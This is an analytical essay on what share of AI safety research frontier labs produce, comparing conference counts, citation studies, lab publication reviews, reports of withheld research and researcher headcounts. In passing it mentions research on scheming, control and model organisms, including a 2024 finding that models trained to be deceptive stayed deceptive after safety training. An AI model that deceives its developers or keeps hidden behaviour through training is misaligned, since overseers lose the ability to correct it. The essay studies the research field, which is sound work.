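OpenAI is absent from ETO's rankings. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reported that it was not a major contributor in the first count either, while Google and Microsoft were among the largest. Cottier and colleagues found that most of OpenAI's papers in OpenAlex lacked the right affiliation label, which may partly explain the absence. The three-conference count avoids this problem because it takes affiliations from the papers themselves, and OpenAI ranks second among the labs in it.

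### The declining share of safety organisations

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers (56%) had a tie to an organisation or funder on the compilers' list. In 2026, 150 of 954 (16%) did. The 2019 percentage is close to meaningless because it is based on only nine papers.

A better comparison is with 2020–2025, when about a third of safety papers had such a tie. About 600 papers had one across all years, and subtracting the five from 2019 and the 150 from 2026 leaves about 445 of the roughly 1,320 safety papers from the years between. The share then fell by about half, to 16% in 2026. The compilers call this "slightly shrinking", which seems too mild. They could not retrieve 45 of the 2026 papers because the titles had changed, but even if all 45 had a tie, that year's share would be only 20%.

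Papers with a tie to an organisation on the list rose from five a year to 150, while papers without one rose from four to 804. This would be expected if many of the newcomers were university researchers who had moved to language models from other parts of machine learning, since they would have no particular reason to join a safety fellowship or apply to a safety funder. The share of papers with a tie may also have fallen partly because the list tends to miss organisations founded after it was compiled.

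The list mixes frontier developers with nonprofits, fellowship programmes, an academic institute and charitable funders, so these figures don't give the labs' share or show whether it rose or fell. Open Philanthropy, the largest of the funders, is credited in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in ten and the Future of Life Institute in eight. A university paper that credits an Open Philanthropy grant counts towards the 16%, but a paper on the same work funded by a government grant does not. If lab papers had become more common while university papers funded by these charities became rarer, the combined share could still have fallen.

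### Work that does not reach the conferences

The count covers only main-conference papers, not the workshop papers, preprints, technical reports and blog posts where the compilers think a large part of safety research appears. They recommend reading their figures as a record of how safety has entered mainstream AI research, not as a survey of the safety field. Labs also publish through their own outlets. *how much of ai labs research is safety* examines 86 Anthropic blog posts from 2021 to 2025.

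Roytburg and Miller counted only conference papers. They had decent reasons to leave out preprints, which nobody has reviewed and which often appear later at a conference, so they would count twice. They also saw no practical way to find every relevant preprint without distorting their co-authorship network. But counting only conference papers probably lowers the labs' share, by an unknown amount, because academic careers depend heavily on conference papers, while a company can publish a result on its own website and lose little by it.

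The table compares the two counts for the largest subfields and several newer ones, which gives some idea of what is missing.

| Subfield | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Adversarial robustness and red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) | 584 | 549 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check) | 164 | 113 |
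| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Control (limiting the harm a model could do if it were working against its developers) | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms (models given a flaw on purpose so that researchers can study it) | 5 | 3 |
| Biorisk | 3 | 1 |
| All safety papers, including other subfields | 2,328 | 2,182 |

The five subfields that look newest, from dangerous-capability evaluations to biorisk, account for 106 papers, or less than 5% of the first count. They are among the subfields most closely tied to the concern that a capable system might deceive its developers or help someone cause a catastrophe. If the labs do much of this work and publish it elsewhere, a conference count will understate their role in the subfields readers are most likely to care about.

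Some of the gap could come from how the papers were sorted. The three-conference count gives each paper a single subfield, so a study of how to watch an untrusted model for sabotage might be listed under monitoring, which has 53 papers, instead of control. The counts for dangerous-capability evaluations, 55 against 11, are also too far apart to take either as exact. Silva and Oduro's separate category for evaluations of harm and trustworthiness, with 91 papers, may include some of the tests that the other project counted as dangerous-capability work. The three-conference count also covers two more years, 2019 and 2026, which must account for some of the difference.

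The two counts also differ on which subfield was largest in 2020. In the three-conference count, adversarial robustness was the largest from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Silva and Oduro classified 56% of the safety papers of 2020 as interpretability and related work. One count includes only 26 papers for that year and the other 34, so the classification of a few borderline papers could produce either result.

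## Papers against citations: five companies and six universities

In the conference counts, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind account for at most about a tenth of safety papers. In the data from Strauss and colleagues, five companies wrote about a third of the safety papers. Their share is larger partly because the study compares them with only six universities. The study also counts citations, which the conference counts leave out. For generative AI as a whole (systems that produce text, images and other content), the five companies wrote 30% of the papers and received 60% of the citations.

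### How the sample came together

The companies are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities are Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington. Strauss and colleagues chose all eleven for their "significant research contributions". The journal *IEEE Access* published a peer-reviewed version of the study in 2026, but it uses the same papers, so the data still end in March 2025.

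The OpenAlex search covered work from January 2020 onwards that had an author at one of the eleven institutions and a term such as "language model", "GPT", "BERT", "transformer" or "foundation model" in its title or abstract. It may have picked up unrelated papers from engineering and medical departments, because a transformer is also a piece of electrical equipment and GPT is an older name for a liver enzyme. Universities have many more of these departments than AI companies do, so stray papers would mostly inflate the universities' total for generative AI. They should matter less for the safety papers, because a language model checked those.

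Strauss and colleagues added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, leaving out product promotions, system cards (the reports that companies publish with new models) and blog posts that only repeated a paper. They did not search Meta's website by hand, so Meta's total is probably too low. The combined set has 9,439 papers, 1,178 of them on safety and reliability. They used a language model to sort the safety papers by title and abstract into eight categories, such as alignment, interpretability, or privacy and security.

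The citation counts came from Google Scholar. A program looked up each title and could accept a close match, so a few papers may have another paper's citations. It found no count for 43 papers.

### The companies' share

| Measure | Five companies | Six universities | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, whole counting | 383 | 795 | 33% |
| Safety papers, fractional counting | 255 | 438 | 37% |
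| All generative AI papers, whole counting | 2,540 | 6,899 | 27% |
| All generative AI papers, fractional counting | 1,527 | 3,578 | 30% |
| Citations of all generative AI papers, fractional counting | 119,845 | 78,858 | 60% |

The rows for all generative AI papers include the safety papers, though the study does not make this obvious. One of its tables has a total of 5,105 author-adjusted papers, while a row labelled "All Generative AI" in another has only 4,412. The difference of 693 is exactly the number of author-adjusted safety papers, so the second table evidently leaves them out of that row.

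It is also odd that the whole counts of safety papers for companies and universities add up to exactly 1,178, since a paper by DeepMind and Stanford should appear in both columns. Strauss and colleagues kept one record for each pair of paper and institution, so 1,178 may be the number of those records, with some papers counted more than once. They report surprisingly little co-authorship between companies and universities. But a paper by Stanford and MIT would count twice for the universities, so the companies' 33% may be slightly too low.

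Under either counting rule, the companies have a larger share of the safety papers than of generative AI papers in general. After the adjustment for authorship, about 17% of the companies' papers concern safety, compared with 12% of the universities'. This comparison, which wasn't possible with the three-conference count, goes against the idea that companies publish on everything except safety. It doesn't show that they spend a larger part of their effort on safety, because a company that published its safety research freely and kept its other research private would produce the same figures.

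These percentages cover only eleven institutions, all American or American-owned, so they are not shares of the world's research. They also depend on how many universities Strauss and colleagues chose to include. If they had added six more with the same output, the companies' share would have fallen from 37% to 23% of the safety papers, and from 60% to 43% of the citations. Plausible candidates include Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which come second and third in ETO's worldwide ranking for 2019 to 2024, with 588 and 494 safety articles. Only 30% of the safety articles ETO found had an American author. The percentages also leave out work by nonprofits, except papers their staff wrote with someone at one of the eleven institutions.

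Strauss and colleagues write that corporations carry out the "vast preponderance" of AI research today. In their table, however, the universities account for 70% of the papers, so the claim could only be true of citations or of research that never becomes a paper.

### Who gets the citations

The table lists the institutions by average citations per paper, covering all generative AI research and adjusting for authorship.

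| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Google DeepMind (with Google) | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| University of Washington | 433 | 13,010 | 30 |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| UC Berkeley | 421 | 9,705 | 23 |
| MIT | 607 | 12,276 | 20 |
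| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |
| New York University | 411 | 7,136 | 17 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together have 21% of the eleven institutions' papers and 48% of their citations. Google DeepMind alone has more citations than the top four universities combined, and 58% of the companies' total. Microsoft's papers average 32 citations, barely more than the University of Washington's 30, so working at a large technology company doesn't seem to be enough to get a paper cited unusually often.

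The pattern is similar for safety papers alone. Anthropic has the most citations, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and each has far more than any of the six universities. The companies are much less dominant by number of safety papers, although Google DeepMind still has more than any of the universities.

The order of the three labs depends on the InstructGPT paper, which has about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors. The dataset includes only an earlier version from OpenAI's website, with no citations. Adding the 13,000 would raise OpenAI's total from 17,709 to about 30,700. It would also put OpenAI well ahead of Anthropic in safety citations, because this one paper has more citations than all of Anthropic's research in the sample. The companies' overall share of citations would rise only from 60% to 63%.

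Strauss and colleagues checked whether the companies' advantage could come from their choice of topics, since some topics attract more citations than others. They used a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict whether a paper was among the 1% most cited:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *β*(topic) + *γ*(group) + *δ*(topic, group)

Here *p* is the probability that a paper is in the top 1%, and *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds. The topic term separates the eight safety categories and non-safety papers. The group term distinguishes companies from universities, and the last term lets the companies' advantage vary by topic. According to Strauss and colleagues, company authorship raised the probability from 1–2% or less to as much as 9%, which they describe as a 4.5-fold increase in the odds.

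The 9% figure can't apply to company papers in general. If the top 1% comes from the sample itself, it contains about 94 papers, and even if the companies had written all of them, those would be only 3.7% of the companies' 2,540 papers. The 9% must therefore come from particular topics, some of which may contain few papers. The regression is still decent evidence that topic alone doesn't explain the gap, but it doesn't control for a paper's age or for whether the paper describes a famous model.

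### What each side studies

Alignment and testing account for most of the companies' lead in safety citations, and company work in both areas accelerated between 2020–2022 and 2023–2025. Alignment includes research on deception and power-seeking, but also on making systems "functional, helpful, and harmless", which is hard to separate from improving a product. The companies may therefore lead in alignment citations without leading in research on systems that deceive their developers. Testing is similarly broad, and includes performance benchmarks as well as checks for dangerous behaviour.

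Ethics and bias is mainly a university subject, though Strauss and colleagues make a weaker claim in their detailed discussion than in their summary, saying only that it is far more prominent in academic work. The companies published notably little research on the safety of AI agents, meaning systems that act over many steps with limited human direction. That finding is probably out of date, since the data stop in March 2025.

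Strauss and colleagues are most concerned about research on products already in use. They searched titles and abstracts for words connected with misinformation, persuasion, medicine, finance, copyright and similar subjects. After adjusting for authorship, they found 67 such papers from companies (4% of the companies' output) and 217 from universities (6%). The gap between companies and universities is two percentage points, so the figures suggest neglect by both more than a special failing of companies. It varies a lot by subject:

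| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Behaviour, including persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 6 | 16 |

The companies nearly match the universities on accuracy, where errors make a product less useful and customers notice. They are far behind on medicine and misinformation, which is at least consistent with the argument about commercial incentives.

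*We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), the AI Disclosures Project's blog post about the study, claims that 96% of the companies' "safety" papers stop short of deployment. But the remaining 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. The 67 papers would be 26% of the companies' 255 safety papers if all 67 were about safety, and many were not. Strauss and colleagues also had two language models examine the testing papers, and the models classified between 15% and 35% as dealing substantially with products in use. The proportion was roughly the same for companies and universities.

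### From citations to influence

Strauss and colleagues conclude from the citations that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI now drive the research agenda. There is some support for this, since a paper with thousands of citations has reached many researchers, and several of the companies' alignment papers introduced methods that others adopted. Strauss and colleagues mention InstructGPT and Anthropic's 2022 paper on constitutional AI, in which a model learns from an AI's feedback based on written principles. But citation totals can also differ for reasons unrelated to the influence of the ideas.

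Age is the simplest explanation. If two papers each gain 20 citations a year, then by early 2025 one from early 2020 has 100 and one from early 2024 has 20, though researchers find them equally useful. Company papers may be older on average, because Google DeepMind's public output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. But age can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic was founded only in 2021 and its papers still average 131 citations.

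The usual remedy is to compare papers from the same year. ETO does this for countries by taking the most-cited tenth of safety articles in each publication year. American authors appear on 44% of those articles, compared with 30% of all safety articles, so the American advantage remains after the correction. The companies' advantage might remain too, but Strauss and colleagues do not report that comparison.

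A famous product also attracts citations, because researchers who test a chatbot tend to cite the paper that describes it, even if they took no ideas from the paper. This problem is probably greatest for the generative AI totals, which can include papers introducing well-known models such as Meta's Llama. It should be smaller for the safety totals, though InstructGPT belongs to both groups because its paper is about alignment and also describes a model.

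Cause and effect are hard to separate here. Strauss and colleagues say that applied alignment research helped bring OpenAI's and Anthropic's products to prominence. If so, the research deserves some credit for the attention the products received. But once millions of people used a chatbot, researchers had a new reason to cite the papers behind it, and those later citations would have come even if a different training method had produced an equally popular chatbot.

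A few papers can also account for most of a total. The nine company papers on medicine have 1,239 citations, while the 53 from universities have 880. The company papers average 138 citations each, but one or two of them could easily account for most of the total. InstructGPT alone would account for 42% of OpenAI's citations if it were included. In such cases, the average is a poor guide to the typical paper. Medians would show whether most company papers receive more citations than most university papers or whether companies just have more of the rare hits. Those hits would still matter, since a few papers may have changed how people train models, but that would be a claim about those papers rather than about company research as a whole.

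Averages also vary greatly between datasets. ETO reports an average of 90 citations per safety article for Carnegie Mellon, while Strauss and colleagues report 19 for the same university's generative AI papers. The datasets differ in subject, period and counting method, so neither figure is wrong, but an average from one can't serve as a benchmark for the other. Safety articles overall average 28 citations, compared with 16 for other AI research, according to ETO.

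Even a perfect citation count would not show where an idea began. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that universities often develop the basic concepts that companies then apply and refine. One of their examples is transformers, an odd choice, since the design came from Google Brain. In a note to the blog post, the AI Disclosures Project limits its claim about who sets the agenda to applied work, because the study did not separate applied from fundamental research.

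Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, tried to measure the spread of ideas more directly, for AI research in general. They treated phrases in abstracts as stand-ins for ideas. For each phrase, they took all the papers that cited an earlier paper containing it and calculated what fraction repeated it in their own abstracts. They did this separately for cited papers from large technology companies, from universities and from the two together. Suppose 200 papers cite company work on "reward models" and 30 of them repeat the phrase, while 100 papers cite university work on the subject and 25 repeat it. The company work has twice as many citations, but a larger share of the papers citing the university work repeat the phrase (25% against 15%).

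To exclude ordinary language, Giziński and colleagues compared how often a phrase appeared in papers that cited an earlier use of it and in papers that did not. A word such as "results" appears everywhere, so it scores low. The phrases that spread most readily were divided about equally among companies, universities and joint papers, even though company papers had a disproportionate share of citations in some areas. They conclude that it is an oversimplification to say large technology companies dominate.

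Repeating a phrase is also an imperfect sign of influence, because a researcher may use it to attack the idea. The balance could also differ in alignment, where some experiments require access to a frontier model. But the result is a good reason not to treat the companies' 60% of citations as 60% of the influence. The most cited papers in that study had authors from both large technology companies and universities, so dividing the credit between them may misdescribe how that work was done.

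## What the labs publish and what they keep

Paper and citation counts include only public research, and frontier developers leave an unknown amount of their safety work unpublished. Any estimate of their share of alignment research therefore depends partly on a guess about that unpublished work.

### Eighty papers from 2022 to 2024

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on "safe AI development" that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They used the term for technical work to make AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or to help people misuse them. They also sorted the papers by topic and predicted which topics the companies would go on neglecting, which keeps the review useful even though it is now a historical record.

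| Topic | What it involves | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Training models on people's judgements, including where people struggle to judge | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translating a model's internal numbers into concepts people can understand | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Keeping performance up on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Testing for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | 11% |
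| Power-seeking tendencies | Measuring and reducing a system's drive to gain resources or influence | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Getting systems to report what they have actually learned | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Building AI on other principles that make safety easier to prove | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | Building flawed models on purpose in order to study the flaw | 1 | 1% |
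| Multi-agent safety | Preventing harm from AI systems interacting with each other | 0 | 0% |
| Control | Limiting the harm a misaligned model could do | 0 | 0% |

Fifty of the 80 papers are about human feedback or interpretability. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers. The review credits it with 12 of 17, although the final category has 19. The 17 may come from an earlier version, which missed some papers because of a coding error.

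The labs may have done relevant work in the categories where Delaney and colleagues counted zero papers. The researchers searched only the companies' own websites and arXiv, where they looked for lab-led papers with certain safety terms in the title. This search missed DeepMind's Melting Pot, a set of scenarios for testing whether AI agents cooperate. DeepMind also had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems, though the team did not describe its work as safety research. Each paper could also have only one topic, so moving one borderline paper into model organisms would have doubled that category's count.

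### Why companies study some topics and not others

Delaney and colleagues knew that published papers were an incomplete guide, so they also considered three incentives a company might have for each kind of research: a better reputation with customers and recruits, easier compliance with regulation, and a more useful product. They left out the values of founders and staff because they could not tell how those values would affect the choice of topics, and because companies may become more profit-driven as the stakes grow.

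Work on human feedback does well on all three. It makes a chatbot less likely to insult people or produce illegal content, and much better at following instructions. But the category also includes speculative methods such as debate, in which two copies of a model argue and a person picks the winner. These may take years to produce useful results, so Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the methods that already work.

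AI companies have several reasons to avoid research on model organisms, which are models deliberately built to have a dangerous trait such as deception. News that a company has built a deceptive model could alarm the public, and the results could give regulators a reason to act. A court may also be more likely to find a company negligent if its own research had revealed the danger. Because the models studied are simpler than the company's best ones, the research also does little to help it improve its products.

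Companies also have weak incentives to work on multi-agent safety, since it is hard to assign blame when systems from several companies interact badly. But a company selling AI agents has a practical reason to make them cooperate. Safety by design would take years of basic research and might mean abandoning deep learning, the method behind all the companies' products.

Delaney and colleagues concluded that these three topics could progress slowly without money or effort from governments, charities and universities. They expected the companies to do somewhat more research on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning, and saw little reason for research on the four largest topics to shrink.

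Some researchers wanted outsiders to work on safety evaluations too, even though companies have many reasons to do this work themselves. A company that writes its own test can make it too easy to pass. Paying someone else to write the test may not solve this, because companies may prefer to hire lenient testers.

### How the predictions have held up

The later evidence is patchy. Strauss and colleagues track company papers by subject, but only to March 2025, eight months past the end of the review's data. The count of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS runs to 2026, but its topic totals combine the labs' papers with everyone else's.

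| Topic | Prediction for the labs in 2024 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Stays large | Companies' alignment papers increased sharply up to March 2025 |
| Safety evaluations | Stays large | So did their testing papers |
| Interpretability and robustness | Stay large | The two largest subfields at the three conferences, counting all authors |
| Multi-agent safety | Little without outside effort | Company work on agents "notably absent" up to March 2025 |
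| Model organisms | Little, except perhaps at Anthropic | Five papers at the three conferences, counting all authors |
| Control | Some growth if outsiders show promise | Nine papers at the three conferences, counting all authors |
| Honesty and power-seeking | Some growth | 34 papers on scheming and deception at the three conferences, counting all authors |

The prediction about multi-agent safety has the most direct support, because Strauss and colleagues' category for agents explicitly includes interactions between agents. But companies have since put far more effort into selling agents, and they may also be doing more research on them. The study's eight categories are too broad to test the predictions about unlearning or safety by design.

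The figures show that hardly anyone at the main conferences took up model organisms, which suggests a problem that the review did not discuss. The review assumed outsiders would take up whatever companies neglected, but university researchers have their own incentives and may also find a topic that companies avoid unattractive.

Work on model organisms is also the hardest to explain by incentives. Anthropic researchers pioneered the approach, and in 2024 they showed that models trained to be deceptive generally stayed deceptive after standard safety training. The review's reasoning implies that a company would be reluctant to do this work and even more reluctant to announce it, though Delaney and colleagues accepted that Anthropic might continue anyway. Their analysis may fit a typical company well enough, but the sample has only three companies, so one with unusual priorities can make a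 prediction about "the labs" wrong.

### Counting posts on the labs' websites

The January 2026 analysis *how much of ai labs research is safety* studied the labs' priorities by examining what share of each lab's own output concerns safety. It covered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023.

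The author used a language model, Gemini Flash, to assign each title probabilities for three labels, which were safety, capabilities and other. The author then rounded the safety probability to yes or no, so a title with a 55% chance of being about safety counted as safety while one with 45% did not. The rounding matters for alignment research because many papers are about making a model both safer and more useful. Finally, the author used a regression to estimate how the probability that an item was about safety had changed over time at each company.

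The estimated share clearly fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. The author had expected Anthropic to be well ahead of the others and concluded that its reputation as the safety company came mostly from its output around 2023.

That conclusion is too strong for the data. The author suggests that Anthropic may have kept up its safety research while posting more about products such as its coding tool, Claude Code. A reader of the cross-posted version also pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on its separate Alignment Science blog, which the program that collected the posts had not searched. The author agreed that a second version should include them.

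Leaving out the second blog could make a rising share of safety posts look like a falling one. To use invented numbers, suppose Anthropic's main site had 20 posts in one year and 30 two years later, with 10 about safety each time. On the main site alone, the safety share would fall from 50% to 33%. But if the second blog had also published 15 safety posts in the later year, the share across both sites would have risen to 25 out of 45, or 56%.

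The three companies' figures also measure different things. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years come to about six a year, so reclassifying one post in an average year would change that year's share by 17 percentage points. DeepMind's index adds nearly 80 papers a year and includes research that a company would never feature on the front page of its website. It also includes many natural science papers, which DeepMind can publish without helping its competitors. These papers lower DeepMind's safety share even if it puts as much of its language-model effort into safety as the others do.

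The confidence intervals for the three companies overlap or nearly do, so ranking them even on this narrow measure would be doubtful. The author fairly describes the result as an accurate measurement of something with a dubious connection to what people want to know.

One commenter thought the important measure was how much of a lab's work on its most advanced language models concerns safety, and doubted that any public source could show this, because labs publish little of their work on these models. According to the commenter, labs rarely release research that would improve a frontier model, but many still publish safety research, including some that is commercially useful. If so, safety makes up a larger share of a lab's publications than of its effort.

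### System cards, risk reports and blogs

The counts of papers leave out some of the labs' most detailed safety work, which appears in system cards and risk reports. System cards, also called model cards, describe how a company tested a new model and what it found. Risk reports set out the dangers a company thinks its models pose and the safeguards it has in place.

Delaney and colleagues only partly cover research blogs. They could include work from a blog if the company's website linked to it as a paper, but they left out research that companies shared in other forms. Anthropic's interpretability team, for example, publishes much of its work on a site called Transformer Circuits. In a 2024 study published there, Templeton and colleagues located concepts such as deception and unsafe code inside a medium-sized language model, and could then change the model's behaviour by turning those concepts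 up or down. This is one of the best-known results in interpretability, but a count of conference papers would not include it.

Companies may also have less reason than before to send such work to a conference. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* suggests that large technology companies now depend less on the top conferences for citations and visibility.

System cards would be hard to add to a paper count because a long one may contain enough experiments for several papers and a short one almost no research. In 2025, Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after making a preview of the model public. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), the lawmakers complained that the card had no substantive detail about external testing and that Google had refused to confirm whether government bodies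 such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part. They regarded the delay as a breach of a commitment Google had made at an international summit.

Counting each card as one paper would give those six pages the same weight as a report based on months of experiments. The existing counts leave out all cards, which treats every company the same way but penalises a company that puts its best safety work into its cards.

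A system card is also weaker evidence than a paper on the same experiments, because the company chooses the tests, runs them and describes the results for a product it is about to sell, usually without independent review. Strauss and colleagues complain that system cards acknowledge the risk of models persuading people but don't describe safeguards to match.

### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

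Google DeepMind is the best-documented case of a lab holding back research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some "strategic" papers about generative AI. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to Slashdot, one of them could not imagine DeepMind releasing something like Google's 2017 transformer research "for general use now".

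An embargo only delays a paper, but the scientists also described work that DeepMind had held back. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, this included studies in which Google's own models performed poorly and studies that revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's. If that is right, the missing papers are not a random sample, and the published record would make the models look better than they are. Outsiders would also be missing safety research they would want to see, since these studies can show that a product is unreliable.

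DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. It said the new policies were meant to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine learning systems, had made a similar complaint under his own name a month before the newspaper report. He left DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025 after seven years at Google. In Carlini (2025), *Career Update*, he writes that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and that he had published only by forcing his way through regardless of the rules. This is a firsthand account of publishing security research, but he kept the details private, and his experience may not be typical, since he blames DeepMind's leadership and praises his immediate managers.

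Carlini expected Anthropic to be more open. As he understood its policy, Anthropic keeps work on training better models and designing products private but publishes safety research, because safety should not be a competitive advantage. He had not yet worked there and based this on more than twenty hours of conversations with its staff. He admitted that he had received assurances another recruit might not get. His account still suggests that the labs may publish very different fractions of their safety work.

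The publication data fit these accounts but don't prove them. Strauss and colleagues chart a steep fall in DeepMind's public papers on generative AI between 2023 and 2024, and suggest that competition and the move towards product work were both responsible. But their chart also shows notable declines at Microsoft and at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which have no commercial model to protect. Gaps in the catalogue for recent papers could have lowered everyone's total, so only the unusually steep part of DeepMind's fall needs a separate explanation.

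Even that part may have little to do with secrecy. Google reorganised DeepMind around its Gemini models, and one former engineer told Nolan that people who thought they had joined a research lab were suddenly asked to build products. Researchers who move to product work will write fewer papers under any publication policy. In that case the missing papers were never written, and it would be a mistake to count them as hidden research.

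The evidence about OpenAI mainly concerns economic research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises a WIRED report that the company had become "more guarded" about negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. At least two employees had reportedly left over this. OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had also hinted at restrictions on publishing when he left in October 2024. None of this shows that OpenAI withholds alignment research, though a company reluctant to publish bad news about jobs might also be reluctant to publish bad news about safety.

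### Reasons for keeping research private

Delaney and colleagues list several reasons why a company might not publish safety research. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, in which case publishing it would help competitors and possibly foreign governments. Describing a defence may help attackers get round it, which is a particular problem for robustness research. Writing a paper also takes time, and an internal memo may be enough.

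Carlini replies that research on the flaws of machine learning should be open by default, because the field has a lot to learn in limited time and no single organisation can work everything out. Other critics are more concerned that restrictions will slow progress in general. In The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the head of a European AI start-up argues that DeepMind's rules will stifle innovation. Start-ups have an obvious interest in free access to Google's research, but the argument could still be right.

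The companies' case for withholding research is strongest for the details of a defence that protects a product in use. It is much weaker for studies showing that a model performs badly, because publishing those would mostly embarrass the company.

### Adjusting the labs' share

Suppose the labs wrote 15 of every 100 public safety papers and outsiders wrote the other 85. If the labs publish only half of their safety work, they really produced 30 papers' worth. The total is then 115, and the labs' share is 26%. If they publish a quarter, they produced 60 out of 145, or 41%. In general, if the measured share is *s* and the labs publish a fraction *p* of their work while outsiders publish everything, then

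true share = *s* / (*s* + *p*(1 − *s*))

The table applies this to three starting points. The three labs account for at most about 10% of safety papers at the main conferences. In Strauss and colleagues' data, five companies have a 37% share when compared with six universities.

| Measured share | Labs publish everything | Labs publish half | Labs publish a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 31% |
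| 15% | 15% | 26% | 41% |
| 37% | 37% | 54% | 70% |

If the labs produce 15% of published safety work, they would account for most of all safety work, published or not, only if they published less than about a sixth of their own. Nobody outside the companies knows what fraction they publish, and the reports about DeepMind do not include one.

Outsiders also leave work unpublished, because projects fail and students graduate, so the correction to the labs' share depends on how much more the labs hold back than everyone else. If the labs publish half their work and outsiders publish 80% of theirs, the labs' share rises from 15% of published work to 22% of all work. It would rise to 26% if outsiders published everything.

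The fraction of research that the labs publish probably varies by topic too, so counts of published papers may not reflect what the labs work on. Delaney and colleagues think interpretability research is fairly unproblematic to publish, but robustness research often isn't. If the three labs published all of their interpretability work but only a quarter of their robustness work, the 10 robustness papers in the review would represent 40 papers' worth of research, about twice as much as the 19 on interpretability.

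Publication delays can lower the labs' measured share even if every paper eventually appears. The number of safety papers at the three main conferences roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025. In a field growing at that rate, a lab that held every paper for six months would publish about 29% fewer papers in any given year than it would without the delay. DeepMind's reported embargo covers only some papers, so the real effect should be smaller.

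The calculation also counts unpublished research the same as published research. That is reasonable for measuring effort, but researchers elsewhere can't check or build on unpublished results. If the labs published a quarter of their work, they would be doing 41% of the safety research but contributing only 15% of the research available to others.

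## Counting the researchers

Counting researchers instead of papers avoids guessing how much work the labs leave unpublished. Four frontier developers employ about 15% of the technical AI safety researchers on the most detailed public list, which dates from 2025. The list probably undercounts lab staff, but it also leaves out many university researchers who work on safety and nearly everyone on a fellowship. These errors bias the labs' share in opposite directions, and nobody has good enough data to tell which is larger.

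### The 2025 list

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is a forum post that lists technical safety organisations and estimates how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) work at each. The author found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, with some data from MATS. Each estimate is "an intuitive guess" based on the organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work. For Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the author tried to include only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability.

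The first version had 70 entries and 645 FTEs, 620 of them at organisations that were still active. A reader noticed that Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs research hackathons, appeared twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. The author replaced the two entries with one entry of 30 FTEs, which brought the total to 629 and the active total to 604.

The post groups organisations by research topic. Grouping the 66 active entries by sector gives this:

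| Sector | Entries | FTEs | Share | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits and independent researchers | 32 | 254 | 42% | METR 31, Apart Research 30, MATS 20 |
| Universities | 17 | 136 | 23% | Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, David Krueger's group 15 |
| Frontier developers | 4 | 90 | 15% | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15, Meta 5 |
| Other companies | 11 | 73 | 12% | Goodfire 29, Conjecture 10 |
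| Government | 2 | 51 | 8% | UK AI Security Institute 50 |

A few of the smallest groups could go in a different row, but moving them would not change the labs' share. The UK AI Security Institute has more people on the list than any lab. Companies have 27% in total, though almost half of that comes from firms that don't train frontier models, such as the interpretability start-up Goodfire.

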